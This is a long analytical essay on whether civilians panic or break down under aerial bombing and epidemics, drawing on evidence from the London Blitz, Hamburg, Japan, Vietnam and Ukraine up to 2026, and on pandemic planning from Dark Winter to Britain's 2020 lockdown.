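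The Civil Defence Committee of the War Cabinet interpreted trekking, in which people who still had homes left each night to sleep somewhere safer, as a symptom of lowered morale. It decided to make no official arrangements for trekkers. In practice, staff at rural rest centres, where homeless people could get food and a bed, could rarely tell trekkers from people who had lost their homes, and would not have turned either away. The policy mainly meant that people slept in worse conditions.

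Ministers were applying the pre-war picture of a population in flight, and the trekkers who left cities at dusk seemed to fit it. Ministers also had no settled definition of morale. According to Mackay, Home Intelligence, the part of the Ministry of Information that monitored the public mood, spent the first two years of the war tracking rumours, complaints and grumbling. Its director did not write until October 1941 that morale must be judged by what a person does. By that standard, the trekkers' morale should be judged mainly by whether they were at work the next morning.

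The Research and Experiments Department of the Ministry of Home Security studied absence from work in many raided towns and found that it depended closely on damage to workers' houses and on nothing else of importance. Trekkers, who left town at night to sleep, lost no more working time than people who slept in their own beds, unless their homes were seriously damaged. The Chief Constable of Lancashire reported seeing nothing resembling panic on the roads. He said the people leaving Liverpool were cheerful and "quietly determined" to spend the night elsewhere.

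Two small towns suffered badly enough to test this finding. In Bootle, beside Liverpool, a week of raids in May 1941 left about one person in four homeless and put eleven of the twelve rest centres out of action. Nearly a fifth of the population trekked. Titmuss did not think the loss of working time was excessive, but it averaged about eight days for each of the town's 24,000 workers, nearly a third of a month's work. People whose houses were uninhabitable lost twice as much time as those whose houses were damaged but usable, so the most likely explanation for much of the absence is that people were looking for somewhere to live.

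In Clydebank, near Glasgow, two nights of bombing in March 1941 left 35,000 of the 47,000 inhabitants homeless, and the number sleeping in the town fell to 2,000. But a good proportion of the workers at John Brown's shipyard turned up the next morning, and the vast majority were back within about two weeks, some of them travelling from billets thirty miles away. A wartime intelligence report reproduced in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* describes a similar pattern in one area after a week of raids, where attendance dropped sharply and then recovered remarkably fast, and few workers used the bombing as an excuse.

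### Why people held together, according to Titmuss

Titmuss tentatively suggested that people could bear the raids partly because they knew they could get away from them. The government kept evacuation voluntary even when Parliament called for compulsion, and shelters and trekking gave people other ways out. Most families did not need to use these as long as they knew they were there. He thought that perhaps the most important "safety-valve" was the power of public opinion to make the government clean up the shelters and rest centres.

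This is plausible but hard to test, because Titmuss counts a way out as support for his theory whether or not people used it. The best evidence is the number of people who left. Greater London lost about 1.44 million people, or 17 per cent of its population, in the weeks around the outbreak of war, when there was no bombing. It lost about 12 per cent during the year that included the Blitz, and that figure includes workers who moved with their factories. More people therefore left in anticipation of bombing than during it, although those most anxious to leave may already have gone before the Blitz began.

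He also gave credit to the services that cared for people after raids. In September 1940 these were inadequate. The rest centres had grown out of the poor law, the old system of relief for paupers. They were overcrowded, and many people did not know they existed. Only about one in seven of London's homeless passed through one, and most people who could went to friends or relatives. By mid-1941 the region had 780 rest centres with room for 105,000 people. Local authorities had found billets for some 366,000 people and carried out first repairs to over a million houses. Good services may explain how people endured the later months of the raids, but not how Londoners coped in the first weeks, when they had much less help.

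Useful work is another part of the explanation. Between 200,000 and 250,000 people, mostly unpaid, staffed the rest centres, canteens, shelters and advice bureaux, and many more served in civil defence. Most civilians also had their families around them, which Titmuss thought might support them better than an army unit supports soldiers. He observed that the most common symptom of psychological disturbance among civilians was bed-wetting, chiefly in evacuated children separated from their parents.

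People also saw the rich carrying on and facing bombs like everyone else. They probably did feel that the risk was shared, but it was not equal. The casualty rate in outer boroughs such as Hampstead was about a third of that in Bermondsey, Finsbury and Westminster. By the end of the war, only 4% of houses in Bermondsey, a poor district, had escaped damage.

Titmuss's most original point is his comparison of families bombed out of their homes, who received public sympathy, with families who lost their income in the 1930s, who were looked down on. The Assistance Board, the state body that gave relief to the unemployed, also made payments to people who had lost furniture and clothing in the raids. Titmuss found that its instructions to staff began to mention courtesy and sympathy during and after the raids of 1940–41, but had not done so in the years of unemployment. He suggested, though he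 would not assert it, that the war prevented neurosis by giving people useful work and a place in the community after years without either.

A simpler explanation is that most people were never hit. Jones calculates that air attack killed 0.3 per cent of London's population over the whole war, and 0.5 per cent in Plymouth and Coventry, the worst-hit towns. In *Public Panic and Morale*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues emphasise both the public's part in its own defence and the Germans' inability to deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area. Outside London the raids were scattered. Between March and May 1941 the bombers spread their seventy deadliest night raids over 24 towns, so most places had weeks to recover. London had no such rest, but its miles of suburbs could absorb the homeless. The British evidence therefore concerns moderate bombing, and heavier attacks on other countries are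 a better test of how far it can be generalised.

### Myth, propaganda and the "Blitz spirit"

The familiar story of a cheerful and united people began as wartime propaganda, and historians have argued about it since the 1960s. According to Mackay, Angus Calder's *The People's War* (1969) restored what the official version had left out, including looting, black marketeering, strikes, hostility to refugees, and panic and defeatism after big raids. Calder still concluded that morale had been shaken at times but had held in the end, but in *The Myth of the Blitz* (1991) he wrote of "widespread fear and paranoia bordering on panic". Clive Ponting went further in *1940: Myth and Reality*. He attributed the traditional story largely to government propaganda and argued that people carried on because they had no alternative.

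Mackay objects, fairly it seems, that Ponting collected every fragment of evidence against the received view and left out almost everything in its favour. For example, Ponting mentions lazy shipyard workers but not the fall in days lost to strikes. Ponting's remark that people had no alternative is also only partly true. People could leave London, and hundreds of thousands did. A docker with a family to feed had less choice, so his attendance at work is better evidence that he was not panicking than that he was enthusiastic about the war.

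Looting, class resentment and black marketeering are good evidence against the idea that the whole nation pulled together. They have little bearing on panic, because none of them involved fleeing or stopped an essential service. Propaganda is a bigger problem for what people told reporters than for work attendance records or death certificates. Ponting himself accepts that morale did not crack.

Juvenile delinquency rose while the other official statistics improved. Titmuss warned against reading the rise as a sign of neurosis. Some of it may reflect closed schools and absent parents. Adults also punished more harshly. Courts ordered 58 boys under fourteen to be birched in 1939 and 531 in 1941, and the number had fallen to 37 by 1944. Prison officials also punished far more convicts in 1941 than in the early 1930s. The raids may have worsened the tempers of magistrates and prison governors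 as much as the behaviour of boys.

Another objection is that the most vulnerable people had already left, so the Londoners who faced the bombs in 1940 were unusually steady. Titmuss raised this himself, but he thought few of them were still away, because so many evacuees had come back by the time the raids began. In the Clydebank area, more than half of the 7,000 schoolchildren had left in 1939, and all but about 300 had returned when the bombers came. Evacuation did save lives, since children were hospitalised with raid injuries at less than half the rate of women. But it does not seem to have removed enough anxious adults to account for the calm.

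### Distress that the records missed

The most serious criticism concerns the medical evidence. In the spring of 1941 Tom Harrisson, a founder of the survey organisation Mass-Observation, wrote to the *British Medical Journal* that doctors were glossing over the psychological effects of the raids. He argued that people who broke down went to bed and stayed there without seeing a doctor. The psychoanalyst Edward Glover thought that distress often appeared as bodily complaints, which doctors treated as physical illness. He complained that a "mass neurosis myth" had given way to an equally inaccurate "no neurosis myth".

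In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues (2004) reviewed the medical literature of the time and found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness had risen appreciably. They left open whether other conditions had become more common, such as indigestion without an ulcer and "effort syndrome", a disorder with symptoms like those of heart disease but no detectable cause. Some of the evidence for such a rise is anecdotal. Jones cites a doctor near Bristol who reported more indigestion after the raids of August 1940, and a psychiatric registrar at Guy's Hospital in London who saw more patients with unexplained symptoms and no history of mental illness. Perforated ulcers are firmer evidence, because doctors can hardly mistake them for a nervous complaint. British researchers found that perforations rose and fell with the bombing, and others reported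 a similar result from Germany.

Durodie and colleagues also suggest that mass neurosis did not appear in the records partly because civilians had little to gain from going to hospital. The compensation rules gave them even less reason to report nervous illness. According to Burney, the government compensated people for shock under a 1939 Act only if a physical injury had caused it. The Ministry of Pensions rejected a railway guard's claim because the nearest bomb had fallen 350 yards away. Its officials believed that "enquiries into neuroses breed neuroses", and at the public's expense. In 1941 the anatomist Solly Zuckerman planned a survey of the mental effects of raids on Hull and Birmingham as an enquiry into behaviour. He wrote that if it was done properly, nobody should get the impression that neuroses were a natural result of air raids.

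Croft argues that the official view and psychiatric diagnosis supported each other. Deciding that a frightened woman was having a normal reaction, or that her trouble predated the war, was a political judgement as well as a medical one, and it limited what the state would have to pay. This weakens Blacker's figure of 3 per cent in particular, which counts only cases that a psychiatrist was willing to attribute to a raid. Croft argues that reactions varied much more than the story of national resilience suggests. But she does not claim to have found many hidden casualties, and she warns against diagnosing people in retrospect when neither they nor their doctors thought they were ill.

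The evidence still supports the claim that Britain under bombing saw neither mass panic nor breakdown. People could have kept going to work despite a large hidden rise in indigestion and sleeplessness, but it would have been hard to pass off half a million hysterical patients as stomach cases. The evidence does not support the claim that civilians came through the raids psychologically unharmed. Titmuss never quite made that claim, since he allowed that suppressed anxiety might emerge after the war. Local government came closest to breakdown. After the raid on Coventry in November 1940 it was, in Titmuss's words, "paralysed by the shock". In Southampton the Regional Commissioner, the government's coordinator for the area, concluded after three days that the local authorities could not cope. Much of the disruption came directly from the bombs, which had destroyed offices and telephone lines,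 but poor preparation and a reluctance to ask neighbouring authorities for help made it worse.

Deaths that the war caused indirectly are much harder to count. About 6,500 more babies died of disease in 1940 and 1941 than in the two years before, though the rising cost of living may account for some of them. Titmuss also compared accidental deaths among children and people over 65 with the peacetime average and found about 6,500 more in the early war years, equal to a tenth of the civilians killed by the enemy. Old people fell on dark stairs, probably because of the blackout, since their accidental deaths began to rise in 1939, before the bombing. Babies suffocated in crowded beds in basements. Between 1941 and 1945 about 130 children drowned in emergency water tanks the authorities had set up on bombed sites and elsewhere.

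## Heavier and longer bombing: Germany, Japan and Ukraine

Air attack killed about 0.3 per cent of London's people over the whole war, and most of the city was still standing at the end. Germany and Japan suffered far worse. In Germany, bombs killed about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 22 million civilians who came under attack. In Japan, the raids destroyed an average of 43 per cent of each of the 68 largest cities. If heavy enough bombing makes a population panic or stop working, it should have done so in these two countries.

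### Hamburg, July 1943

British and American aircraft attacked Hamburg seven times between 25 July and 3 August 1943. They killed more than 40,000 civilians, according to the published introduction to a report by the Police President of Hamburg (1943). This was about twice as many people as died from bombing in the London region in 1940 and 1941 combined. A web project hosted by Stanford University gives figures of 44,600 civilian deaths and 9,000 tons of British bombs. On these figures, even with a firestorm, the raids killed about five people per ton, whereas the British Air Staff had planned before the war for about seventeen.

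In the worst raid the fires merged and drew in winds of 150 miles an hour. People who stayed in the shelters suffocated from carbon monoxide, and those who came out faced flames and high explosives. The History Learning Site, a popular history website, calls the victims "panic-stricken". Disaster researchers do expect panic in these rare conditions. But most of those who ran had good reason to. Some of the survivors had jumped into the canals and stood for hours in water up to their necks.

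On 29 July the authorities told all non-essential civilians to leave Hamburg, and about a million people fled, taking exaggerated stories with them. *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) cites an official in Würzburg, some 250 miles to the south, who reported on 11 August that eyewitnesses from Hamburg were talking of half a million dead. The paper was produced by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, which the American government set up in 1944 to assess the results of its bombing. By the Survey's count, fewer than a million Germans had left home because of air raids before June 1943, and nearly 4.9 million had done so by March 1945. The movement was fairly orderly until late 1943 and chaotic after that.

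Hamburg nevertheless went back to work. A separate American study of the city's economy found that it had regained about 80 per cent of its former productivity within five months, which would have been impossible if most workers had stayed away. But factory managers told the Survey that workers' efficiency fell by 10 to 15 per cent after the July raids and by 20 to 25 per cent within a year. One said that his plant had always met its production targets, but only because they had been lowered by a fifth or more.

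### What Germans told the interviewers

The Survey's Morale Division interviewed 3,711 German civilians in 34 towns and cities in June and July 1945. All of them lived in the American, British or French zones of occupation, so the sample left out the east. Each person answered one of two questionnaires. The first, for people who had been through raids, asked directly about bombing. The second asked about the war in general and raised bombing only at the end, so that respondents would bring it up themselves if it had mattered to them.

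Interviewers asked people whether they had ever reached a point where they simply did not want to go on with the war. Fifty-eight per cent said they had, another 5 per cent had reached that point but recovered, 24 per cent had never reached it, and 13 per cent had never wanted the war. Asked what had been hardest for civilians, 91 per cent named bombing and 10 per cent named food shortages. Psychologists and social scientists who read 500 of the interviews in full judged that 17 per cent of these people had low morale when the war began and 78 per cent when it ended.

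Germans interviewed by the occupying Allies a few weeks after defeat had good reason to say they had tired of the war early. The Survey's staff trusted percentages based on such answers less than comparisons between groups who had answered the same questions. They also analysed 2,200 captured letters that German civilians had written during the war. The letters describe much the same fear and exhaustion, although the writers had to worry about censors and often did not want to alarm relatives at the front.

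The Morale Division grouped the towns by the total weight of bombs that had fallen on each, so comparing the groups shows whether heavier bombing kept lowering morale. The figures below come from the general questionnaire.

| | No bombing | Light (about 500 tons) | Medium (about 6,000 tons) | Heavy (about 30,000 tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High morale on a combined index | 56% | 51% | 42% | 44% |
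| Willing to surrender unconditionally | 51% | 54% | 59% | 59% |
| Believed leaders wanted the best for the people | 62% | 52% | 44% | 48% |
| Listened illegally to Allied broadcasts | 27% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Average days off work in 1944 | 17 | 22 | 21 | 24 |

German morale fell as bombing rose from nothing to about 6,000 tons. A further fivefold increase had almost no effect on attitudes, and on some measures morale was slightly better in the most heavily bombed cities. The Survey concluded that the Allies would have lowered morale more by spreading light raids over as many towns as possible.

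There was little sign that the heaviest raids had made people defiant. About half of those interviewed said they did not blame the Allies, and resentment was no more common in heavily bombed towns than in towns that had not been bombed. The Survey preferred two other explanations. The first was that people with the lowest morale had left the worst-hit cities, so the interviewers met only those who had stayed or come back. The second was that the heaviest raids produced apathy, which can look like good morale in a police state because apathetic people do as they are told.

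If the first explanation is right, the table understates how heavy bombing affected the people who were bombed. Comparing individuals partly avoids this problem. Among people the raids had not personally affected, 59 per cent had high morale. This fell to 53 per cent among those who had suffered only property damage, and to 35 per cent among the worst affected, who included people with injuries or a casualty in the immediate family. The extra tons dropped on a city seem to have mattered much less than what had happened to a person's own household.

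### Low morale and steady work

The Survey measured attitudes separately from behaviour. By the start of 1944 three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, but most of them went on working. In September 1944 German industry lost about 4 per cent of its planned working hours directly to raids and another 11 per cent to illness, leave, lateness and other causes. Outright sabotage was rare. Only four of 58 industrial informants in five heavily bombed cities knew of a case.

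The Survey attributed this mainly to terror, and also to habits of work and obedience. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in every 1,200 for a political or religious offence. Death sentences, counting both Germans and foreign workers, rose from fewer than 100 in 1939 to 5,336 in 1943, of which 182 were for looting bombed houses. Because a German who stayed at home risked arrest, good attendance in a German factory is weaker evidence of steadiness than good attendance in a British one.

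Behaviour in Germany did get worse, but it fell well short of panic. In the last months of the war, workers missed nearly 20 per cent of scheduled hours, against 7.4 per cent in eleven British war plants in the spring of 1941, although the German figure includes holidays. The Survey estimated that output per hour worked fell by 10 per cent or more. Looting and theft made up a growing share of crime in Hamburg and Bremen, and according to a report from Freiburg, "decent" people had joined in. By March 1945 nobody was turning up for work at one group of firms in Bremen. This was breakdown in the strict sense, but Allied armies were already inside Germany, and the Survey did not attribute it to bombing alone.

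The Survey's summary report of September 1945, quoted by the historian Sharon Ghamari-Tabrizi, acknowledged that morale had declined but said that Germans "continued to work efficiently" for as long as the means of production remained. The Morale Division's own figures, however, show a tired workforce producing less each hour under the threat of prison.

### Japan in 1945

The Survey repeated the exercise in Japan. Between 10 November and 29 December 1945, interviewers of Japanese ancestry questioned about 3,150 civilians, chosen as a cross-section of the population. The sample excluded some outlying regions, including all of Hokkaido, and anyone who had served in the armed forces. *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947), by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, explains why its staff did not judge morale by behaviour alone. In a police state, people who have lost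 hope may still go to work because they fear the police and do not know that their neighbours feel the same. The staff also did not count fear as low morale. By morale they meant mainly confidence in victory and solidarity with other people.

The Survey's *Summary Report* on the Pacific war records that 64 per cent of Japanese said that at some point before the surrender they had felt personally unable to go on with the war. Of these, the largest group blamed air attack, a quarter blamed shortages of food and other supplies, and fewer than a tenth blamed military defeats. Yet 68 per cent of the whole sample had expected defeat to bring brutality, starvation, enslavement or annihilation.

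The evidence that bombs were the main cause is weaker than these answers suggest. Morale was only slightly lower among people who had been bombed than among people who had not. The Survey explained the small difference by arguing that the effect of bombing had spread everywhere, because Japan is compact, everyone could see the American bombers overhead, and evacuees carried the news into every district. Hunger may instead explain much of the decline in morale. Japan normally imported about a fifth of its food, and its rice imports had fallen by half in 1943 and almost stopped by 1945. The interviews cannot separate the effects of hunger and bombing, because the worst raids and the worst shortages both came in the last months of the war. People's memories are also a poor guide to numbers. The interviews implied that the raids had killed about 900,000 people, whereas estimates from official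 Japanese sources came to about 330,000.

Behaviour changed more in Japan than in Britain or Germany. The Survey estimated that more than 8.5 million people, about a quarter of the urban population, left the cities. Plung (2023), in *The Impact of Urban Evacuation in Japan during World War II*, puts the number above 10 million. The government had planned an orderly and selective evacuation, but most people left only when raids were imminent or had already burned their homes. About a third of the evacuees were war workers, and only one in nine of those workers said they left because their workplace had moved.

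Japanese cities relied on residents to fight fires, and many abandoned their posts when the raids overwhelmed them. Of all bombed civilians, they came closest to making an essential service fail by ceasing to cooperate. It is hard to call this panic, because buckets and hand pumps were little use against a mass incendiary raid and those who stayed were likely to burn. The evacuation of the cities badly hurt the war effort, but it also got millions of people out of danger.

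The workers who remained were often absent. Three in five admitted to missing at least one day of work in the war months of 1945, and two in five to missing more than fourteen. Sickness was the most common reason, followed by the need to provide for their families. The Survey found that workers with the very highest morale were absent less often, but it found no link between morale and absence among the rest. People stopped trusting their leaders and each other, but they did not revolt. They spent their energy on finding food and shelter for themselves.

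### Fear, adaptation and the atomic bombs

In Britain most people seemed to get used to air raids. In Germany only about a third said they had, and more than half said they had stayed as frightened as ever or become more so. But about seven in ten of the foreign forced labourers the Survey questioned, who had lived under the same bombs, said they had got used to the raids. The labourers saw the bombers as a sign that liberation was coming, while the Germans saw them as a sign of defeat.

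How badly their first serious raid frightened them also affected Germans' lasting fear more than the number of raids that followed. Of those whom it had badly frightened, 48 per cent went on being afraid, compared with 29 per cent of those whom it had frightened a little. In *Air war and emotional stress*, a study for the RAND Corporation, the psychologist Irving Janis (1951) offered an explanation based on British, German and Japanese evidence and an idea from the psychiatrist J. T. MacCurdy. Someone who hears bombs fall a few streets away and is unharmed learns that raids are survivable and becomes less afraid. Someone who is buried by a bomb or sees a relative die learns the opposite. Every raid on a large city produces many more distant misses than near ones, so the population as a whole may grow calmer while a minority grows steadily more afraid.

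This theory explains much of the British record, including how few civilians had symptoms that doctors traced to a raid. It also implies that adaptation should fail when most people in a city have had a near miss. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the most extreme test, because in each city a single bomb gave almost everyone a near miss at once and without warning. The Survey described the immediate reaction in the two cities as "indescribable terror and panic". Janis examined the survivors' accounts and agreed about the terror, but found much less support for a mass panic in which people behaved wildly or trampled others. He thought the emotional reactions were broadly similar to those after very heavy conventional raids. He expected training and realistic warnings before an attack, which he called emotional inoculation, to reduce the shock.

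His evidence came largely from interviews held within months of the bombing, too early to show lasting illness. Doctors were slow to look for long-term psychological harm among survivors of the atomic bombs. The American psychiatrist Robert Lifton did not begin his interviews in Hiroshima until 1962. He found people still preoccupied with death and with guilt at having survived.

### Can bombing civilians force a surrender?

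Douhet and Trenchard had expected bombed civilians to make their governments give in. The best-known case against them is *Bombing to Win* (1996), by the American political scientist Robert Pape, who examined more than thirty air campaigns. He distinguished punishment, which hurts civilians until their government gives in, from denial, which destroys the government's ability to carry out its military plans. He argued that denial sometimes worked but punishment almost never did, because modern states can impose great suffering on their people and bombed civilians seldom have the means or the inclination to rise against their rulers.

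Pape argues that even Japan is no exception. Its leaders held out through the worst of the fire raids in the spring of 1945. He attributes their surrender in August to the naval blockade, the loss of Okinawa and the Soviet attack on Manchuria, which convinced them that they could not defeat an invasion. The Survey had also concluded that low morale did not defeat Japan. Its staff estimated that the government would have surrendered before the end of 1945 even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet declaration of war.

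But the Survey thought morale had played an indirect part. Some of Japan's leaders feared an uprising at home more than surrender, so falling morale strengthened the faction that wanted peace. On 12 August 1945 the navy minister, Mitsumasa Yonai, told a colleague that the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack were, in a sense, gifts from heaven, because they let the government end the war without admitting that conditions inside the country were the reason. Civilians may therefore have influenced the decision without revolting, because some leaders feared that they would revolt.

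Barry Watts, a former American air force officer, also objected in the journal *Security Studies* that Pape's few numerical codes could not capture the complexity of an air campaign. John Warden, who had helped to plan the air attack on Iraq in 1991, argued that precision weapons had made the older record a poor guide. Neither objection gives much support to the original theory, since precision bombing is mostly aimed at a government's forces and leaders. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, ran statistical tests on a larger set of cases. They too found that bombing was more likely to succeed when the target was militarily vulnerable, and that civilian vulnerability made no detectable difference.

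The Netherlands fits the pattern least neatly. Its army surrendered on 14 May 1940, hours after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and the Germans threatened to do the same to Utrecht. The threat to civilians clearly influenced the Dutch commander, but he was also losing the land battle, and the decision was his, not that of a rebellious public.

In all these studies, a link between bombing and resistance may run in either direction, because governments tend to bomb places that are already hostile. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín (2018), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, avoided this problem for the American war in Vietnam. American officials rated the security of each South Vietnamese hamlet by feeding the answers to 169 questions into a computer, which calculated a score from 1 to 5 and then rounded it to the nearest whole number. Military planners saw only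 the rounded grade and directed more air strikes at hamlets with worse grades.

A hamlet that scored 2.49 was almost identical to one that scored 2.51, but it got a worse grade and therefore more bombs. Comparing hamlets just above and below each threshold comes close to a randomised experiment. Dell and Querubín found that bombing increased the military and political activity of the communist insurgents. It also weakened local government and reduced participation in non-communist civic groups.

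This is the strongest causal evidence on bombed civilians, but it concerns villages in a guerrilla war. The villagers could turn to an armed opponent of the government that was bombing them, whereas people in London and Hamburg could not. The study also measured how people acted under bombing but not how tired of the war they were, and exhausted people may still join the insurgents.

### Ukraine to December 2026

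Ukraine has been under attack for much longer than London or Hamburg was. Russia invaded in February 2022, and since that autumn it has repeatedly bombed power stations, substations and heating plants, so that civilians lose light and heat in winter. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology has regularly asked Ukrainians how long they are willing to endure the war.

In September 2026, 62 per cent of Ukrainians said they were ready for the war to last as long as necessary, almost unchanged since the summer, according to the Ukrainian news report *Украинцы готовы к длительной войне*. In October the figure was 63 per cent. The October survey also asked about a winter in which Russian strikes would at times leave part of the population without electricity, heat or working sewers. Berger (2026), in *Ukrainernes motstandsvilje holder seg høy*, reports that 76 per cent would still want to continue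 armed resistance, while 15 per cent would accept Russia's demands. Support for resistance was lowest in the east, close to the front, at 58 per cent.

By early December the share of Ukrainians willing to endure the war had fallen to 55 per cent. The institute interviewed 1,026 adults by telephone between 21 November and 2 December, with a margin of error of about 4 points (Grushetskyi, 2026, *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*). A fall of 7 or 8 points between two samples of that size is probably real. But few of those who left the majority had decided to give up. The share who could not say how long they would endure rose from 11–13 per cent to 18 per cent, and *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (h.ua, 2026) reports that 61 per cent still rejected handing over the whole of Donbas. The institute linked the new uncertainty to Russian attacks on civilians,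 politics at home and abroad, and the start of winter with its power cuts.

In Kyiv the share who were willing fell from 76 to 63 per cent, while in the east it rose from 47 or 48 to 56 per cent. The regional figures are much less reliable than the national one, because a sample of about a thousand probably includes only a hundred or so people from Kyiv.

Ukrainians also describe their own lives more favourably than an outsider might expect. In the same survey, 9 per cent said that their hardship was no longer bearable, 32 per cent that life was hard but bearable, and 56 per cent that things were all right or not too bad, according to *Готовность украинцев терпеть войну*. In 2020, before the full-scale invasion, another Ukrainian institute found that 34 per cent called their situation unbearable. Titmuss thought that the Second World War had given the British poor a place in the community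 that unemployment had denied them, and something similar may have happened in Ukraine. People may also be comparing their lives with those of neighbours who have lost a home or a son. Differences between the two institutes' methods may explain part of the gap.

These surveys leave out people who have gone abroad since February 2022 and those living under Russian occupation. The Survey had the same problem in Germany, where people with low morale had moved away from the heavily bombed cities before the interviewers arrived. The United Nations estimates that in 2025 more than five million Ukrainians were living abroad as refugees and over three million more had fled to other parts of the country. Fleeing was sensible, not panicked, but it has separated families and taken workers and children out of the country, perhaps for good.

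People can be willing to endure a war and still be unwell. In a World Health Organization assessment in October 2024, 68 per cent of Ukrainians said that their health had worsened since before the war. The most common problem was mental health, which 46 per cent reported.

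## Pandemics

Londoners in 1940 faced the bombing together, in shelters or in the homes of friends who took them in. In an epidemic, friends may be infectious, and keeping away from a sick neighbour may be the most useful thing a person can do. Disaster sociologists had found that people in danger help one another, but they had mostly studied fires, floods and storms, so their finding did not show how people would behave in an epidemic.

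### Dark Winter, 2001

On 22 and 23 June 2001, senior American figures met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to play the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. In the script, *Dark Winter* (Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, 2001), doctors confirm twenty cases in Oklahoma City on 9 December 2002. By 22 December there are 16,000 cases in 25 states, 1,000 people are dead and the vaccine has run out.

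In the script, the public behaves badly from the first evening, when hospital staff stay away from work on the mere suspicion of smallpox. Six days later crowds are mobbing vaccination clinics, two people have died in a riot in Philadelphia, and 20 of Oklahoma's 138 hospitals have closed. After another week millions of people are jamming the roads out of infected cities. A family in New York holds off the police with guns, and five people die. The players received a memo on the legal basis for martial rule, and their advisers recommended penalties for spreading "dangerous information".

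The exercise could not show whether Americans would do these things, because the organisers had written the riots in advance. They also assumed that the total number of cases would grow tenfold with each generation of infection, from 3,000 in mid-December to 3 million in early February. Later that year the epidemiologists Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature*, from historical outbreaks, that one case would typically infect between 3.5 and 6 other people. If each case infected five others, the same 3,000 cases would lead to about 375,000 in the third generation.

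Although the script includes riots, Oklahoma, the worst-hit state, stays remarkably calm, and the president's advisers call public confidence critical for stopping the disease. Most of the violence comes from a vaccine shortage, which makes it closer to a bank run than to panic. The country has 12 million doses, and people know that they need one within days of exposure. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes the exercise as a way for advocates of biodefence to convince officials of a threat whose likelihood nobody could assess. A month after the exercise, Nunn told a House hearing that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. After the attacks of September 2001, the government ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American, which made sense whether or not crowds would have rioted for it.

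Smallpox was also a reasonable disease to choose for a forecast of disorder. Palladium's essay *The Myth of Panic* summarises the historian Samuel Cohn's survey of hundreds of epidemics. Cohn found that before the nineteenth century epidemics almost never set off violence or persecution, except during the Black Death in Germany and the Low Countries. From the nineteenth century on, some epidemics did, but only those of plague, cholera and smallpox.

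### The public as a partner

Within months, Glass and Schoch-Spana (2002) objected to this way of planning in *Bioterrorism and the People*, arguing that planners treated the public as bystanders who would get in the way. They proposed five guidelines, which CIDRAP News set out in *Public could play positive role in response to bioterrorism, experts say* (2002). Health authorities should recognise that panic is "rare and preventable", give churches, unions, schools and businesses real work to do, plan for families to nurse patients at home, provide timely and credible information, and maintain the public's trust before they need it.

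Their most recent evidence was the response to the anthrax letters of autumn 2001. Some Americans rushed to buy gas masks or antibiotics, but in a poll on 21 October, 70 per cent said they had not considered it. This is weak evidence about pandemics, because the letters infected only 22 people and anthrax does not pass from person to person.

A telephone survey of 2,545 American adults, reported in Relias Media's *Truth may be the first casualty after a bioterrorism incident*, gave a better reason to doubt the scripted mobs. Only two-fifths said they would go to a vaccination site if officials told them to during a smallpox outbreak. The researchers did not attribute this reluctance to panic or ignorance. Answers to a hypothetical question are a poor guide to what people would do in a real outbreak nearby, but the survey raised the possibility that planners would face empty clinics. *Whose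 crisis?*, based on interviews with health officials and medical staff about the 2009 flu pandemic, describes a similar mismatch. The interviewees had worried that the public would panic, but they ended up explaining a failed vaccination campaign.

### "Behavioural fatigue"

In early 2020 British officials had a different worry, that the public would tire of restrictions. On 9 March Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer, told a press conference that if the government acted too early people would "understandably get fatigued". Three days later Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, said that people might get fed up with staying at home just when they most needed to be there. The United Kingdom went into lockdown on 23 March, two weeks after Italy.

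No one has accepted responsibility for the idea of behavioural fatigue. In *Behavioral Fatigue*, Harvey (2020) looked for its source, first with David Halpern, who ran the Behavioural Insights Team, which applied psychology to policy, and then with the government's committee of behavioural scientists. Both the team and members of the committee denied being the source. An unnamed official said that Whitty was the main advocate, partly because he had seen patients stop taking their prescribed medicine. The Behavioural Insights Team later wrote that it had been fairly confident that people would encourage one another to do the right thing. On 13 March, SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, recorded that the evidence for people tiring of quarantine was "not strong but the effect is intuitive". By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists had signed an open letter asking the government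 to publish its evidence.

Harvey, who signed the letter, looked for that evidence himself. In Hong Kong during the 2009 flu pandemic, people kept their distance less and less over thirteen surveys, but they had also become less worried about infection, so they may have thought the risk was lower. Some Canadians who had been quarantined during the 2003 SARS outbreak kept avoiding crowds after their release, which is the opposite of fatigue. Harvey concluded that the evidence was too weak to constrain policy. He also said that behavioural fatigue "is not a real phenomenon", but weak evidence for an effect does not show that it is absent.

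The delay mattered because infections were doubling about every three days, which multiplies them fivefold in a week. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* cites modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, nearly half of those in the first wave. The reduction is less than fivefold, probably because people had already begun to cut their contacts in the week before the lockdown.

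It is unclear how many of those deaths the fatigue theory caused. Pagel points out in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that SAGE itself recommended a lockdown only days before it happened, so the theory probably delayed serious discussion of a lockdown but may not have changed its date. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) attributes the error to a belief that people reason badly in a crisis and so become "part of the problem". The same low opinion of the public can evidently lead to forecasts of too much fear or too little.

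### What people did in 2020

People in many countries changed their behaviour before their governments told them to. In Britain, according to Jones, the number staying at home rose before the order, and some schools closed on their own initiative. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2021) used mobile-phone records of visits to 2.25 million American businesses to compare places in the same local economy but on either side of a county or state border, where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by 60 per cent overall, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that. Customers started to stay away before the orders, came less often where more people had died, and moved from crowded shops to quieter ones.

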